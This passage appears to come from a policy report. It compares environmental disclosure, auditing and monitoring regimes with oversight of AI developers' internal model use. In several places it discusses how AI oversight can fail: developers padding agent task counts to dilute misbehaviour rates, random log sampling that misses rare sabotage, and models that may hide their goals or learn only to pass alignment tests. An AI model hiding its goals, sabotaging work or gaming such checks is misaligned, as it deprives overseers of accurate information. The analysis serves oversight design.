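MassDEP measures progress using a fixed set of chemicals and industries whose reporting thresholds have not changed since 2007. It publishes the results both with and without adjusting for production.

| | 2007 (million pounds) | 2024 (million pounds) | Change | Change adjusted for production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 792 | 375 | −53% | −71% |
| Byproduct | 75 | 51 | −33% | −59% |
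| Shipped in products | 271 | 227 | −16% | −49% |
| Releases on site | 6.2 | 1.6 | −74% | −84% |
| Transfers off site | 25 | 27 | +6% | −35% |

The adjustment is meant to separate cleaner production from lower production. Each plant reports a production ratio, which is its output this year divided by its output last year. In the department's example, a plant makes 1,000 machine parts and 100 pounds of byproduct in one year, then 900 parts and 80 pounds in the next. The ratio is 0.9, so the adjusted byproduct is 80 ÷ 0.9, or about 89 pounds. The plant therefore gets credit for an 11% reduction, although its byproduct fell by 20%.

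Over several years, the ratios multiply. If Q is the reported quantity in year t and r is the production ratio for each year, the adjusted quantity is

A(t) = Q(t) / (r(2008) × r(2009) × … × r(t))

By 2024 the product of the ratios was 1.63, meaning production had grown by 63%. Small errors in the ratios compound. If plants had overstated their ratio by 1% each year, the true growth would have been about 38%, and the adjusted fall in byproduct would be 51% instead of 59%.

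The adjusted figures are better for judging whether managers improved their processes, but the raw figures are better for judging the danger. Off-site transfers fell by 35% relative to production, yet slightly more toxic waste left the plants in 2024 than in 2007. The gap between adjusted and raw figures could be far larger for AI. A developer that halved its agents' rate of misbehavior while using ten times as many agents would have five times as many incidents.

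Part of the fall in chemical use had little to do with better planning. One plant, Styrolution, accounted for over a quarter of the 2007 total and stopped operating in the state in 2014. Its closure could explain about half of the raw decline. Reported use fell by 26% between 2014 and 2015, while the production measure fell by only 1%, so most of the closed plant's chemical use apparently still counts as a saving in the production-adjusted figures.

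The figures also exclude trade secrets, so a plant that starts claiming secrecy for a chemical looks like one that has stopped using it. As in the 1990s, plants can drop out of the figures by falling below a threshold. Of the 26 facilities that stopped reporting in 2024, 13 had fallen below a threshold and nine had closed. Three others had failed to report and faced enforcement.

### Plants in states with and without planning laws

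Even perfect figures for Massachusetts could not show what the act achieved, because releases were falling across the country. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared changes in toxic releases between the 14 states that adopted planning rules in the 1990s and the rest. If releases fell from 100 to 60 in the planning states and from 100 to 80 elsewhere, the comparison would attribute a drop of 20 to the planning laws, not 40. This method removes the effects of national trends and of permanent differences between plants.

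Plants under planning laws were more likely to take steps to prevent pollution at its source, and they cut their total releases more. Stavins and Miller put the difference at 30% in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, the final report on the grant behind this research. Coglianese and Nash put it at nearly 60,000 pounds per plant in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*. That is more than twice what the average Massachusetts plant released in Bennear's study of reporting thresholds, so a typical plant there can't have cut that much. The estimate is for the 14 states together, and large plants in other states probably account for much of it.

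Bennear controlled for residents' environmental preferences, other regulations and the characteristics of plants and their owners. This makes her evidence stronger than the before-and-after figures for the national inventory, but such controls are never complete. A legislature may pass a planning law just as the public is turning against local polluters, who would then have cleaned up without the law. Plants in planning states may also have had an extra reason to drop below the reporting threshold if doing so freed them from the plan and an annual fee as well as the report, as it did in Massachusetts. Some of the extra reduction could therefore be releases that continued but were no longer reported.

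The comparison also can't separate the effect of the plan from the effects of the requirements and help that came with it. The 14 states required plants to file public progress reports, and only four states required yearly public figures on chemical use, so the result is weak evidence of what reporting use achieves. Massachusetts also offers plants free technical help. OTA, the state office that employs the advisers, says they must keep what they learn confidential unless the plant agrees otherwise or they find an imminent threat. Such help may matter a good deal, since *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* found that state programmes that made prevention cheaper significantly reduced releases. Programmes that helped regulators monitor plants could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether the regulators could verify the reports.

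The extra reductions tapered off about six years after a state adopted its law, according to *When Management-Based Regulation Goes Global*, an essay in The Regulatory Review by the law professor Cary Coglianese. Plants may have run out of cheap improvements rather than become dirtier again.

### Plans that nobody has to carry out

Under the Massachusetts act, a plant can write an excellent plan and ignore it, because the law does not require any reduction in use or releases. Coglianese explains that penalising firms for missing their own targets would discourage them from setting ambitious ones. California, by contrast, bound AI developers to their published frameworks. Massachusetts only requires a plant to explain, in its next update, why it did not carry out an option it had chosen, and that explanation goes into the plan, which stays at the plant.

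MassDEP says only that "many" facilities carry out the options they identify, which is too vague to show how often planning leads to action. Coglianese and Jennifer Nash interviewed managers at companies covered by the act, and quite a few said that planning had become largely a paperwork exercise. The managers also confirmed that the effects can wear off within a few years, once a plant has made the easiest and cheapest changes. Interviews can't show how common this was, but the managers' accounts fit the timing in Bennear's data.

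It matters whether plants act on their plans. EPA found that when plants across the country carried out projects to reduce pollution at its source, their reported releases dropped sharply in the same year and kept falling for at least five years before levelling out. The projects may not have caused the whole decline, because plants choose when to start them, perhaps often when they are replacing equipment anyway.

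Coglianese and Nash explain why requiring firms to plan could work even if the law doesn't require them to act. Looking for improvements takes time and money, so a firm may never discover that a different solvent would save it money. Once the law has forced it to look, it has a strong reason to make the changes that pay for themselves. It has much less reason to make expensive changes, but many participants at the workshop that Coglianese and Nash describe thought the largest environmental gains required them.

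### Requiring analysis as well as a figure

Stavins and Miller conclude that planning rules are suitable when risks are hard to measure, firms differ greatly, and regulators would struggle to gather the information for a conventional rule. All three conditions hold for internal AI use. Stavins and Miller add that planning effort must be closely connected to lower risk. That connection is much less certain for AI, because researchers may study a model without finding out whether it is hiding its goals, whereas engineers who study a leaking process can usually find the leak.

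AI developers would also have weaker financial reasons to act on what they found. A factory saves money when it wastes less solvent. Some AI safeguards would save money too, such as stopping agents from deleting the company's data, but having people review more of the agents' work would slow research. If the Massachusetts pattern held, a planning duty would quickly lead developers to adopt the safeguards that save money, then do little to bring about those that slow research.

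Including the developer's analysis could still make a report more useful to officials. If California required internal-use summaries to list the safeguards a developer had considered, what each would cost and why the developer had rejected some of them, an official could challenge those reasons without estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

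## Greenhouse gas, drinking water and mine safety disclosure

The effects of three other American disclosure rules are easier to isolate than those of the Toxics Release Inventory, and firms seem to have behaved better under all three. Factories that had to publish their greenhouse gas emissions cut them by about 8%. Mines had fewer injuries once their owners had to include safety records in financial reports, and water utilities that had to mail reports to their customers broke fewer drinking water rules. Some firms also made themselves look better than they were. Water utilities took extra samples to avoid violations, and some power companies may have run dirtier plants where they did not have to report.

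Each rule required some firms to disclose but exempted similar ones, so researchers could compare the changes in the two groups, as Bennear did for states with and without planning laws. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

Power plants, water utilities and mines had also been reporting much of this information to the government for years. The firms already knew the figures, so any improvement probably came from showing them to new readers.

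### Factories and their greenhouse gases

Since 2010 the EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program has required most industrial facilities that emit at least 25,000 metric tons of greenhouse gases a year to report their emissions. Energy use in about 2,200 homes produces that much. The program's main purpose was to collect data for future climate policies, such as a carbon tax, and it does not limit emissions.

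Facilities certify their own figures. EPA software checks the reports for errors, according to *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023). The law allows fines of up to $37,500 a day, but the paper reports that the agency had not yet taken any enforcement action under the programme.

Tomar compared American factories with Canadian ones from 2010 to 2013. The Canadian factories had been publishing their emissions for years, so little changed for them in January 2012, when the EPA published its first figures. After that date, American factories' emissions fell by 7.9% relative to Canadian ones.

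Canada is a reasonable comparison because its economy and energy markets move with those of the United States. But Canadian factories made up only a tenth of the sample. Fracking had also greatly increased the supply of natural gas in the United States, which gave American factories another reason to burn less coal and oil. Tomar adjusted for regional gas prices and for each industry's own trend. Adjusting for industry trends shrank the estimate considerably, so anything that adjustment missed could matter too.

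Tomar found little sign that the American factories cut emissions by making less or by moving production abroad. The cuts were concentrated in industries such as cement, whose products are too heavy to ship far, and companies raised investment by 2.5% of assets relative to Canadian ones. Emissions per unit of output fell by about 7%, nearly as much as total emissions. The evidence for this last result is weaker, because Tomar had to infer output from other pollutants, and the fall was no longer statistically significant after the full set of adjustments.

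Studies of other countries found similar results. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) found that companies listed in Britain cut emissions by about 16% after a law required them to report those emissions in their annual reports, though other estimates for the same law are about half as large. *Mandatory GHG disclosure and corporate emissions* (Tan, Luo and Su) compared many countries and found that disclosure rules also reduced emissions in companies' supply chains. Those emissions would have risen if companies had simply moved polluting work to their suppliers.

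### Learning from rivals' figures

Tomar attributes much of the fall in factory emissions to benchmarking. For example, the manager of a cement plant may know roughly how much cement a local competitor sells. Once the competitor's emissions are public, the manager can work out which plant burns more fuel per ton of cement.

The most convincing test uses a delay in publication. In 2012 factories could see one another's figures for 2010 but not yet for 2011. If managers were learning from published figures, factories that looked dirty beside their rivals in the 2010 data should have made larger cuts in 2012. If dirty factories were improving for some other reason, such as replacing old equipment, the 2011 data should have predicted the cuts better because it was more recent. Only the 2010 figures predicted the cuts.

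Three other results fit this account:

- The spread of emissions within American industries shrank by 20–31%, depending on the measure, relative to Canadian ones.
- Factories whose owners had a habit of looking up competitors' financial filings cut their emissions by about 7 percentage points more than others did.
- By 2013 factories' fuel-burning processes had become 6.3% more similar to those that their cleaner rivals had used in 2010, and 3.4% less similar to those of their dirtier rivals.

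The last result has no Canadian comparison, so factories might have converged on the cleaner processes anyway. Owners who study their competitors may also be better managers. But neither possibility explains why the older, public figures predicted the cuts but the newer, secret ones did not.

Measurement alone seems to have done much less. In 2010 and 2011 factories had to measure their emissions and report them to the EPA, but nobody else could see the results. Tomar found no significant fall in emissions in those years. Tomar had to estimate earlier carbon dioxide emissions from records of carbon monoxide, which burning fuel also produces, and the result is imprecise, compatible with anything from a 3% fall to an 11% rise.

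This result matters for internal AI use because California's quarterly summaries go only to state officials, just as the factories' first reports went only to the EPA. The parallel is imperfect because most factories already had a good idea of how much fuel they burned, while an AI developer that starts counting its agents' unauthorised actions may learn something new. Still, Tomar's study does not support the hope that confidential reports will improve conduct simply by making firms measure what they report.

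Factories could learn from one another because the published data were detailed, often covering individual boilers and furnaces. The EPA received 766 letters about its proposed reporting rules for fuel combustion, most of them from manufacturers who called the requirements excessive and wanted to report only a total for each facility. They worried about cost and about revealing commercial secrets. AI developers would have stronger reasons to object, because a rival that learned how a company organises its automated research might copy its research methods as well as its safeguards.

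### Power plants above and below the threshold

Tomar left out power plants, which had reported their emissions to the government long before 2010. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021) studied them for that reason in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*. The older data were public but hard to use, and they included plants too small for the new programme. Yang and colleagues could therefore compare large and small plants from 2004 to 2018 to see what happened when the large plants' emissions became easy to look up.

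The reporting plants cut their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity by about 7% relative to the others, or about 130 pounds per megawatt-hour. Other versions of the calculation gave cuts of between 4% and 10%. Part of the cut seems to have come from switching fuel, since coal and oil plants in the programme were more likely than those outside it to change their main fuel.

Cheap gas is an obvious alternative explanation. Yang and colleagues respond that the reporting threshold was arbitrary, so a coal plant just above it should have had no more reason to switch to gas than a similar plant just below it. This is a good argument for plants near the threshold, but their main comparison includes plants of all sizes. A large coal plant that runs all year saves far more by switching to cheap gas than a small generator that runs only a few days a year. Yang and colleagues also cite earlier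 work by Matisoff, who found that state reporting rules had no effect on power plants' emissions.

Yang and colleagues found that when a company owned plants on both sides of the threshold, emission rates rose at its plants that did not have to report, compared with plants owned by companies outside the programme. They put the increase at between 25% and 56%, but these figures are differences in logarithms, equivalent to actual increases of about 28% and 74%. They found no significant change in the average rate across all of a company's plants, and concluded that companies had shifted emissions to plants that did not have to disclose them.

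There are reasons to doubt that this cancelled most of the benefit. The comparison group, companies with no reporting plants, supplied only about 50 of the 744 yearly observations (7%). The study also measured emissions per unit of electricity, which need not change when a company moves output from one plant to another.

The threshold also limits how much pollution a company can hide. Suppose a large plant emits a million tons a year and cuts this by 7%, or 70,000 tons. A small plant that emits 20,000 tons can add less than 5,000 before it must report. The company would need more than 14 such plants to take on all 70,000 tons, but the average company in the sample owned only one or two plants outside the programme. Imprecise data may therefore explain the lack of a measurable change in company-wide emissions as much as evasion does. If companies did shift emissions, that is better evidence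 that they disliked disclosure than that disclosure achieved nothing.

### The proposal to end most greenhouse gas reporting

In September 2025 the EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* proposed removing the reporting duty from most types of source and suspending it for most of the oil and gas industry until the 2034 reporting year. According to the agency's fact sheet *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026), 46 categories of source would no longer have to report. About 8,200 large emitters currently report, according to E&E News' *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*.

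The EPA had not finalized the proposal by mid-October 2026, but it had twice postponed the next reports. Facilities' 2025 figures were due on 31 March 2026. The agency first moved the deadline to 30 October and then, on 8 October, to 10 March 2027, according to a notice on its reporting site. One reason, according to EPA (2026), was to let facilities benefit from any changes the agency makes to the rules for 2025. The public will therefore get those figures about a year late, and may never get them.

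Some companies that have to report want the programme to survive. The Environmental Defense Fund's *The road ahead* describes objections to ending it from companies and trade associations in oil and gas, manufacturing, aviation, finance and technology. These groups use the data for investment decisions, tax credits and trade. But Santarsiero (2026), in *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America’s Greenhouse Gas Data*, reports that the oil and gas industry tried to save the federal system while weakening the rules on reporting methane.

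### Reports mailed to water customers

American water utilities have had to give their customers a yearly report on contaminants and violations since 1999. Utilities serving at least 10,000 people had to mail the report, while smaller ones could usually publish it in a newspaper. Regulators already received the test results, so the main change was that customers now received them by mail.

In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead followed 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. The larger utilities that had to mail the reports reduced their total violations by 30–44% and their more serious, health-related violations by 40–57%.

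Large and small utilities differ in more than their mailing duties, and large ones may have found it easier to pay for better treatment in those years. The size of the effect is still surprising, because households can rarely change their water supplier and the utilities had no sales to lose. The utilities presumably worried about complaints, the local press and the officials who oversee them. An unreleased AI model also has no customers who could leave, and the water study suggests that disclosure can sometimes work without that threat. However, the people who received water reports drank the water, and few people have such a direct reason to read about an AI company's internal models.

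### Extra samples

Some utilities had an easier way to avoid violations. Water systems test for coliform bacteria, which can indicate contamination, and the number of samples they take each month depends on how many people they serve. Under the rule then in force, a system that took fewer than 40 samples a month violated the standard if more than one was positive, while a system that took 40 or more violated it only if more than 5% were positive.

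A utility could therefore take extra samples to dilute a bad result. If 3 of its 40 samples were positive, the rate was 7.5% and the utility was in violation. If it took another 20 samples and all were clean, the rate fell to 5% and it complied. Above 40 samples, a utility with *k* positive results needed at least 20*k* samples in total to stay within the limit.

The jump at 40 made one extra sample unusually valuable. Suppose each sample has a 3% chance of being positive. A utility that takes 39 samples has about a 33% chance of getting two or more positives, which is a violation. If it takes 40 samples of the same water, it can have two positives and still comply, so its chance of a violation drops to about 12%.

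Bennear, Katrina Jessoe and Olmstead looked for this behaviour in *Sampling Out* (2009), using monthly records from more than 500 Massachusetts systems from 1993 to 2003. They found that the systems with the most to gain from extra samples were the most likely to take them. They also estimated that utilities would have had a significant number of additional violations if they had taken only the samples the law required.

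This was legal, and extra testing can be useful if it finds contamination that the required samples would have missed. But it makes the 2008 result harder to interpret. Utilities large enough to take around 40 samples a month also had to mail reports to customers. Once they had to tell every customer about a violation, they had a stronger reason to avoid one by taking extra samples. Some of the fall in violations may therefore have come from more samples rather than cleaner water, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

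AI developers could do the same with any reported rate. A company that had to disclose the share of tasks in which its agents broke a rule could lower that share by giving them thousands of trivial tasks. Reporting the number of incidents as well as the rate would make this visible.

### Safety records in financial reports

The US government inspects mines and publishes their safety records online. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks, required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to repeat those records in their financial reports. Because the records were already public, the rule is an unusually clean test of the effect of making information more prominent.

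Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not have to file such reports. Citations for safety violations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%. Labour productivity also fell, by 0.9%.

Mines report their own injuries, so managers worried about investors might have reported fewer. Managers had less control over citations, which government inspectors write. The loss of productivity also suggests the mines changed how they worked, because safety precautions take time and a company that only improved its paperwork would have no reason to produce less.

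Congress passed the law three months after an explosion killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia mine owned by a publicly traded company. So other publicly traded companies may have improved safety because of the disaster, or because regulators and journalists were watching them more closely. Christensen and colleagues considered such explanations and concluded that the wider circulation of the records was the more likely cause.

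### Comparing the effects

| Who had to disclose | What changed for readers | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Large factories | Most emissions figures became public for the first time | Emissions down 7.9% |
| Large power plants | Public figures became easier to find and compare | Emissions per unit of electricity down 7% |
| Larger water utilities | Test results arrived by post | Violations down 30–44% |
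| Mine owners that file financial reports | Public safety records appeared in those reports | Citations down 11%, injuries down 13% |

A count of violations can exaggerate a modest improvement, which may help explain why the water result looks far larger than the rest. Suppose a utility's monthly contaminant readings are spread evenly between 90 and 110, and the legal limit is 100. Half of the readings are over the limit. If the utility lowers every reading by 5%, only about a quarter are over, so violations fall by about half although the water is only slightly cleaner. An AI rule that counted only incidents above a severity threshold could magnify small changes in the same way.

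All four groups of firms reported on something that people knew how to measure. A power plant's carbon dioxide emissions can be calculated closely from the fuel it burns, laboratories can test water, and inspectors' citations are recorded. The figures still contained errors and could be gamed, but a manager who wanted a better figure generally knew what to change. No comparable method exists for working out how likely an internal AI model is to cause a catastrophe.

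Each group also had readers with a reason to care, although researchers disagree about which ones mattered. Yang and colleagues credit shareholders, because emission rates fell by about 10% at plants owned by listed companies and 6% at others. That difference was not statistically significant in a direct test, but plants owned by companies in the S&P 500 made significantly larger cuts. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the public, and the cuts were larger at factories whose owners were not listed. Both may be right, since Tomar studied factories and Yang's group studied power plants. Studies of toxic releases left similar doubts about how much investors mattered.

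Tomar's evidence points to politicians instead. Factories cut their emissions by about 5% more when their state's senators had usually voted for climate bills. Congress had largely given up on pricing carbon by then, so companies seem to have responded even to a fairly remote threat of regulation. AI developers may respond similarly to the prospect of stricter laws, but probably only if legislators can see the developers' figures.

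None of these disclosure rules required firms to improve, but a poor record also carried risks. A factory with high emissions risked tighter regulation, a water utility risked angry customers, and a mine's owner had to show its safety record to investors. California's confidential summaries create little risk of this kind, because a developer whose summary compared badly with its rivals' would face no reaction from the public or from those rivals, who would never see it.

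## Independent checks on self-reports in Gujarat and China

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal pollution as legal. When researchers changed how auditors were chosen and paid, and had others recheck their readings, false reports fell by about 80% and the dirtiest factories polluted less. In China, reported air pollution rose by 35% when automatic monitors replaced local officials' figures. Some AI developers have begun to give outside evaluators access, but the developers still choose the evaluators and can remove much of the evidence from what they publish.

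### How factories in Gujarat bought their audits

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court decided that government inspections were failing to control pollution. It ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. An audit team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, took readings and sent its report to the factory and to the state's pollution control board.

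The rules required auditors to have technical degrees and renew their certification every two years. Auditors could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

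The board considered the audits useless and barely reviewed them. Industry groups then asked the court to abolish the audits because the board did not follow up on them. The board did punish factories, though, and in the year before the experiment it cut off water or electricity at least once to about 10% of those in the study.

### The experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board on all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to submit these audits. Most of them made textiles. The researchers randomly put about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

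1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

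An auditor who cheats regularly is likely to have a false report rechecked eventually, even if each report has only a one-in-five chance. If the colleges choose each visit independently, the chance that they recheck at least one of *n* false reports is 1 − 0.8^n, which is 89% for ten reports.

Factories were randomly assigned to the new rules, so the two groups should have differed little in other ways. This makes the evidence stronger than the comparisons between American states or between American and Canadian factories.

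### How the researchers detected false reports

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of factories still under the old rules, without telling their auditors that this might happen. For suspended particles, a common air pollutant, the auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit, including 73% at between 75% and 100% of it. The rechecks found 19% in that range and 59% over the limit.

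The auditors reported many readings just below the limit, but the rechecks did not find this cluster. They would have found it if the readings were real and clustered there because factories cleaned up only as much as the law required, or because the board had set the limit to suit them. The rechecks also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported, presumably because it was cheaper for auditors to write down a number just under the limit than to measure anything.

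Across all the air and water pollutants, the results were roughly as follows.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to rechecks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firms reported more violations at factories under the new rules, so the new rules didn't work by attracting more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued at these factories. Auditors put 39% of particle readings in the band just below the limit, while the rechecks put 14% there.

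### What happened to pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules. For one common measure of organic waste in water, a standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre at factories whose waste water got no further treatment, so a fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre. A very dirty factory could cut that much and still exceed the legal limit of 30 milligrams per litre.

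Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because factories cleaned up where an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty. When the board's own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time. For pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

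The size of the fall is uncertain because a few factories under the old rules had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves the estimate, to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues believed the extreme readings were real, because those factories had a history of violations. The new rules also did not increase the number of factories that submitted audits, and around 30% submitted none in each year.

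### Which changes mattered

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. There were too few factories to test them separately, and Duflo and colleagues expected them to depend on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. Without random assignment, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. If the fee were too low, even an assigned auditor would have to skip measurements.

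There is some weaker evidence about two of the parts, pay for accuracy and rechecks. Reported pollution at factories under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just as pay began to depend on accuracy. But all these auditors moved to the new pay scheme at the same time, so another change then could have caused the rise. Auditors also seemed to report more accurately at factories under the old rules after the colleges had rechecked one of their clients, which suggests that the risk of a recheck mattered on its own.

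The reform cost roughly $1,300 per factory, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300. They followed it for only two years and warned that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

### China's automatic monitors

In China, local governments rather than firms did the misreporting. The central government gave them targets for reducing air pollution and incentives to meet those targets, but they reported their own progress, according to VoxDevTalk's *Technology as a tool for governance* (2020), an interview with the economist Guojun He.

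Chinese cities switched to automatic air pollution monitoring on different days. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) used these switches to detect false reports through regression discontinuity, which compares figures just before and just after a cut-off. The air should not suddenly get dirtier on the day a city changes its monitoring, so a jump in reported pollution that day points to an error in the old figures. Bad weather might explain a jump in one city, but it would not coincide with the switch in city after city.

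Across 654 such comparisons, reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. If the automatic figures were right, officials had been reporting 100 units of PM10 for every 135 in the air, omitting about 26%.

In a working-paper version of their study, Greenstone and colleagues found that poorer cities and more polluted ones under-reported more. The most polluted cities presumably had the most to hide. New equipment might read higher than old equipment even without cheating, but that would not easily explain the link with income.

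After the change, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters, and such searches strongly predict purchases. The old figures had apparently led people to buy too little protection. The searches are good evidence that people responded to the corrected figures, but not that the air became cleaner.

If outsiders start counting AI incidents, the first independent figures may also be higher than the developers' own. A developer that agreed to independent counting would then look worse than a rival that didn't, even if its models were just as safe.

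### Who picks and pays the checker

Auditors in Gujarat could lose clients if they reported pollution honestly, and local officials in China could miss their targets. An AI evaluator's incentives likewise depend on who picks it, pays it and can dismiss it.

Illinois's ban on paying AI auditors by result solves only part of this problem, because an auditor on a flat fee could still lose next year's contract over a harsh report. Gujarat's old rules even required factories to change auditors every three years, and that did not solve the problem.

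A large auditor with a valuable reputation might resist the pressure better than Gujarat's small firms did. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can help, but argue from recent American experience that it is unreliable even when a few firms dominate the market. They also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn how a client works, which would suit audits of AI companies.

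The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes something close to the Gujarat reform. A federal clearinghouse would accredit AI auditors, fund them through industry fees and assign them to developers. But the fee scheme would be opt-in, whereas the factories in Gujarat could not choose whether to join. The developers with the most to hide would have the least reason to sign up. Some proposed laws would instead use government examiners, who would not depend on developers for work. But officials can also have reasons to want good figures, as the Chinese case shows.

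### What AI evaluators may publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. Both companies offered "embedded" evaluation, in which outsiders work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. A letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton soon set out conditions for these arrangements, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

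Both companies privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), which cites two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that published findings could reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff could take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

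Some of these fears are reasonable, because an evaluator who sees how a company trains its models learns things that would be valuable to competitors. But another person told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect is sometimes what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. If employees watch the evaluators, staff may also be less willing to raise concerns with them.

The companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it doesn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators may say when it has made large cuts. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026)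 reports both replies and adds that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

Anthropic has chosen its own evaluators. In September it picked the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. An evaluator with that much at stake in the partnership may hesitate to publish a damaging report. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for how evaluators should report.

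In October Anthropic also gave METR employee-like access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

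The terms let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, came under the same terms. Disclosing redactions is much better than making them silently, because readers know that evidence is missing. But they can't judge whether the missing evidence supports METR's conclusions, so they have to trust METR. A second evaluator with the same access could recheck some of METR's work, as the colleges did with Gujarat's auditors, without making secrets public.

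### What outsiders could measure for themselves

Computing use is probably the easiest thing to check without relying on a developer's word. If the developer rents computers from a cloud company, an auditor could compare the developer's report with the cloud company's own record of how many machines were used and for how long. If the developer owns its data centres, the auditor would need logs directly from the machines, and could use electricity bills as a rough check. The results might have to stay confidential, since Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists computing data among the information the company considers commercially sensitive.

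Computing logs can show that 10,000 chips ran for a week, but not necessarily whether the chips were serving customers or doing automated AI research internally. An auditor would often have to rely on the developer's own labels to tell these apart, but could check the labels by inspecting a random sample of jobs.

Auditors could sample records of AI agents' actions in the same way. Suppose a developer reports no violations in a set of agent sessions, but 1% of the sessions contain one. An auditor who reads 300 sessions at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. If only one session in 100,000 contains a violation, the chance drops to 0.3%. Random checks can expose a developer that hides common problems, but they would usually miss a rare act of sabotage. They work only if the auditor draws the sample from complete records that the developer can't edit.

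No log or sample can directly show whether a model is hiding its goals or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" AI safety is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Developers publish alignment test results, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests.

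Better access does not solve this problem. METR saw far more at Anthropic than the public can, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what it meant. In Gujarat, a recheck could expose a false reading because the college and the auditor measured the same pollutant in the same way. But two honest evaluators of an AI model could see the same evidence and still disagree about how dangerous the model is.

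## Confidential reporting in aviation and to the US Environmental Protection Agency

California's reports on internal AI use go to a few state officials, so neither the public nor rival developers can react to them. Older confidential regimes have mostly drawn reports of honest mistakes and minor violations. Pilots and other aviation workers send NASA about 100,000 reports a year, and NASA has used them to warn of thousands of hazards. Companies that report their own violations to the EPA mostly report paperwork failures. In 2007, a voluntary disclosure helped Southwest Airlines avoid a penalty while it kept flying planes it had not checked for cracks.

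### When it pays to confess

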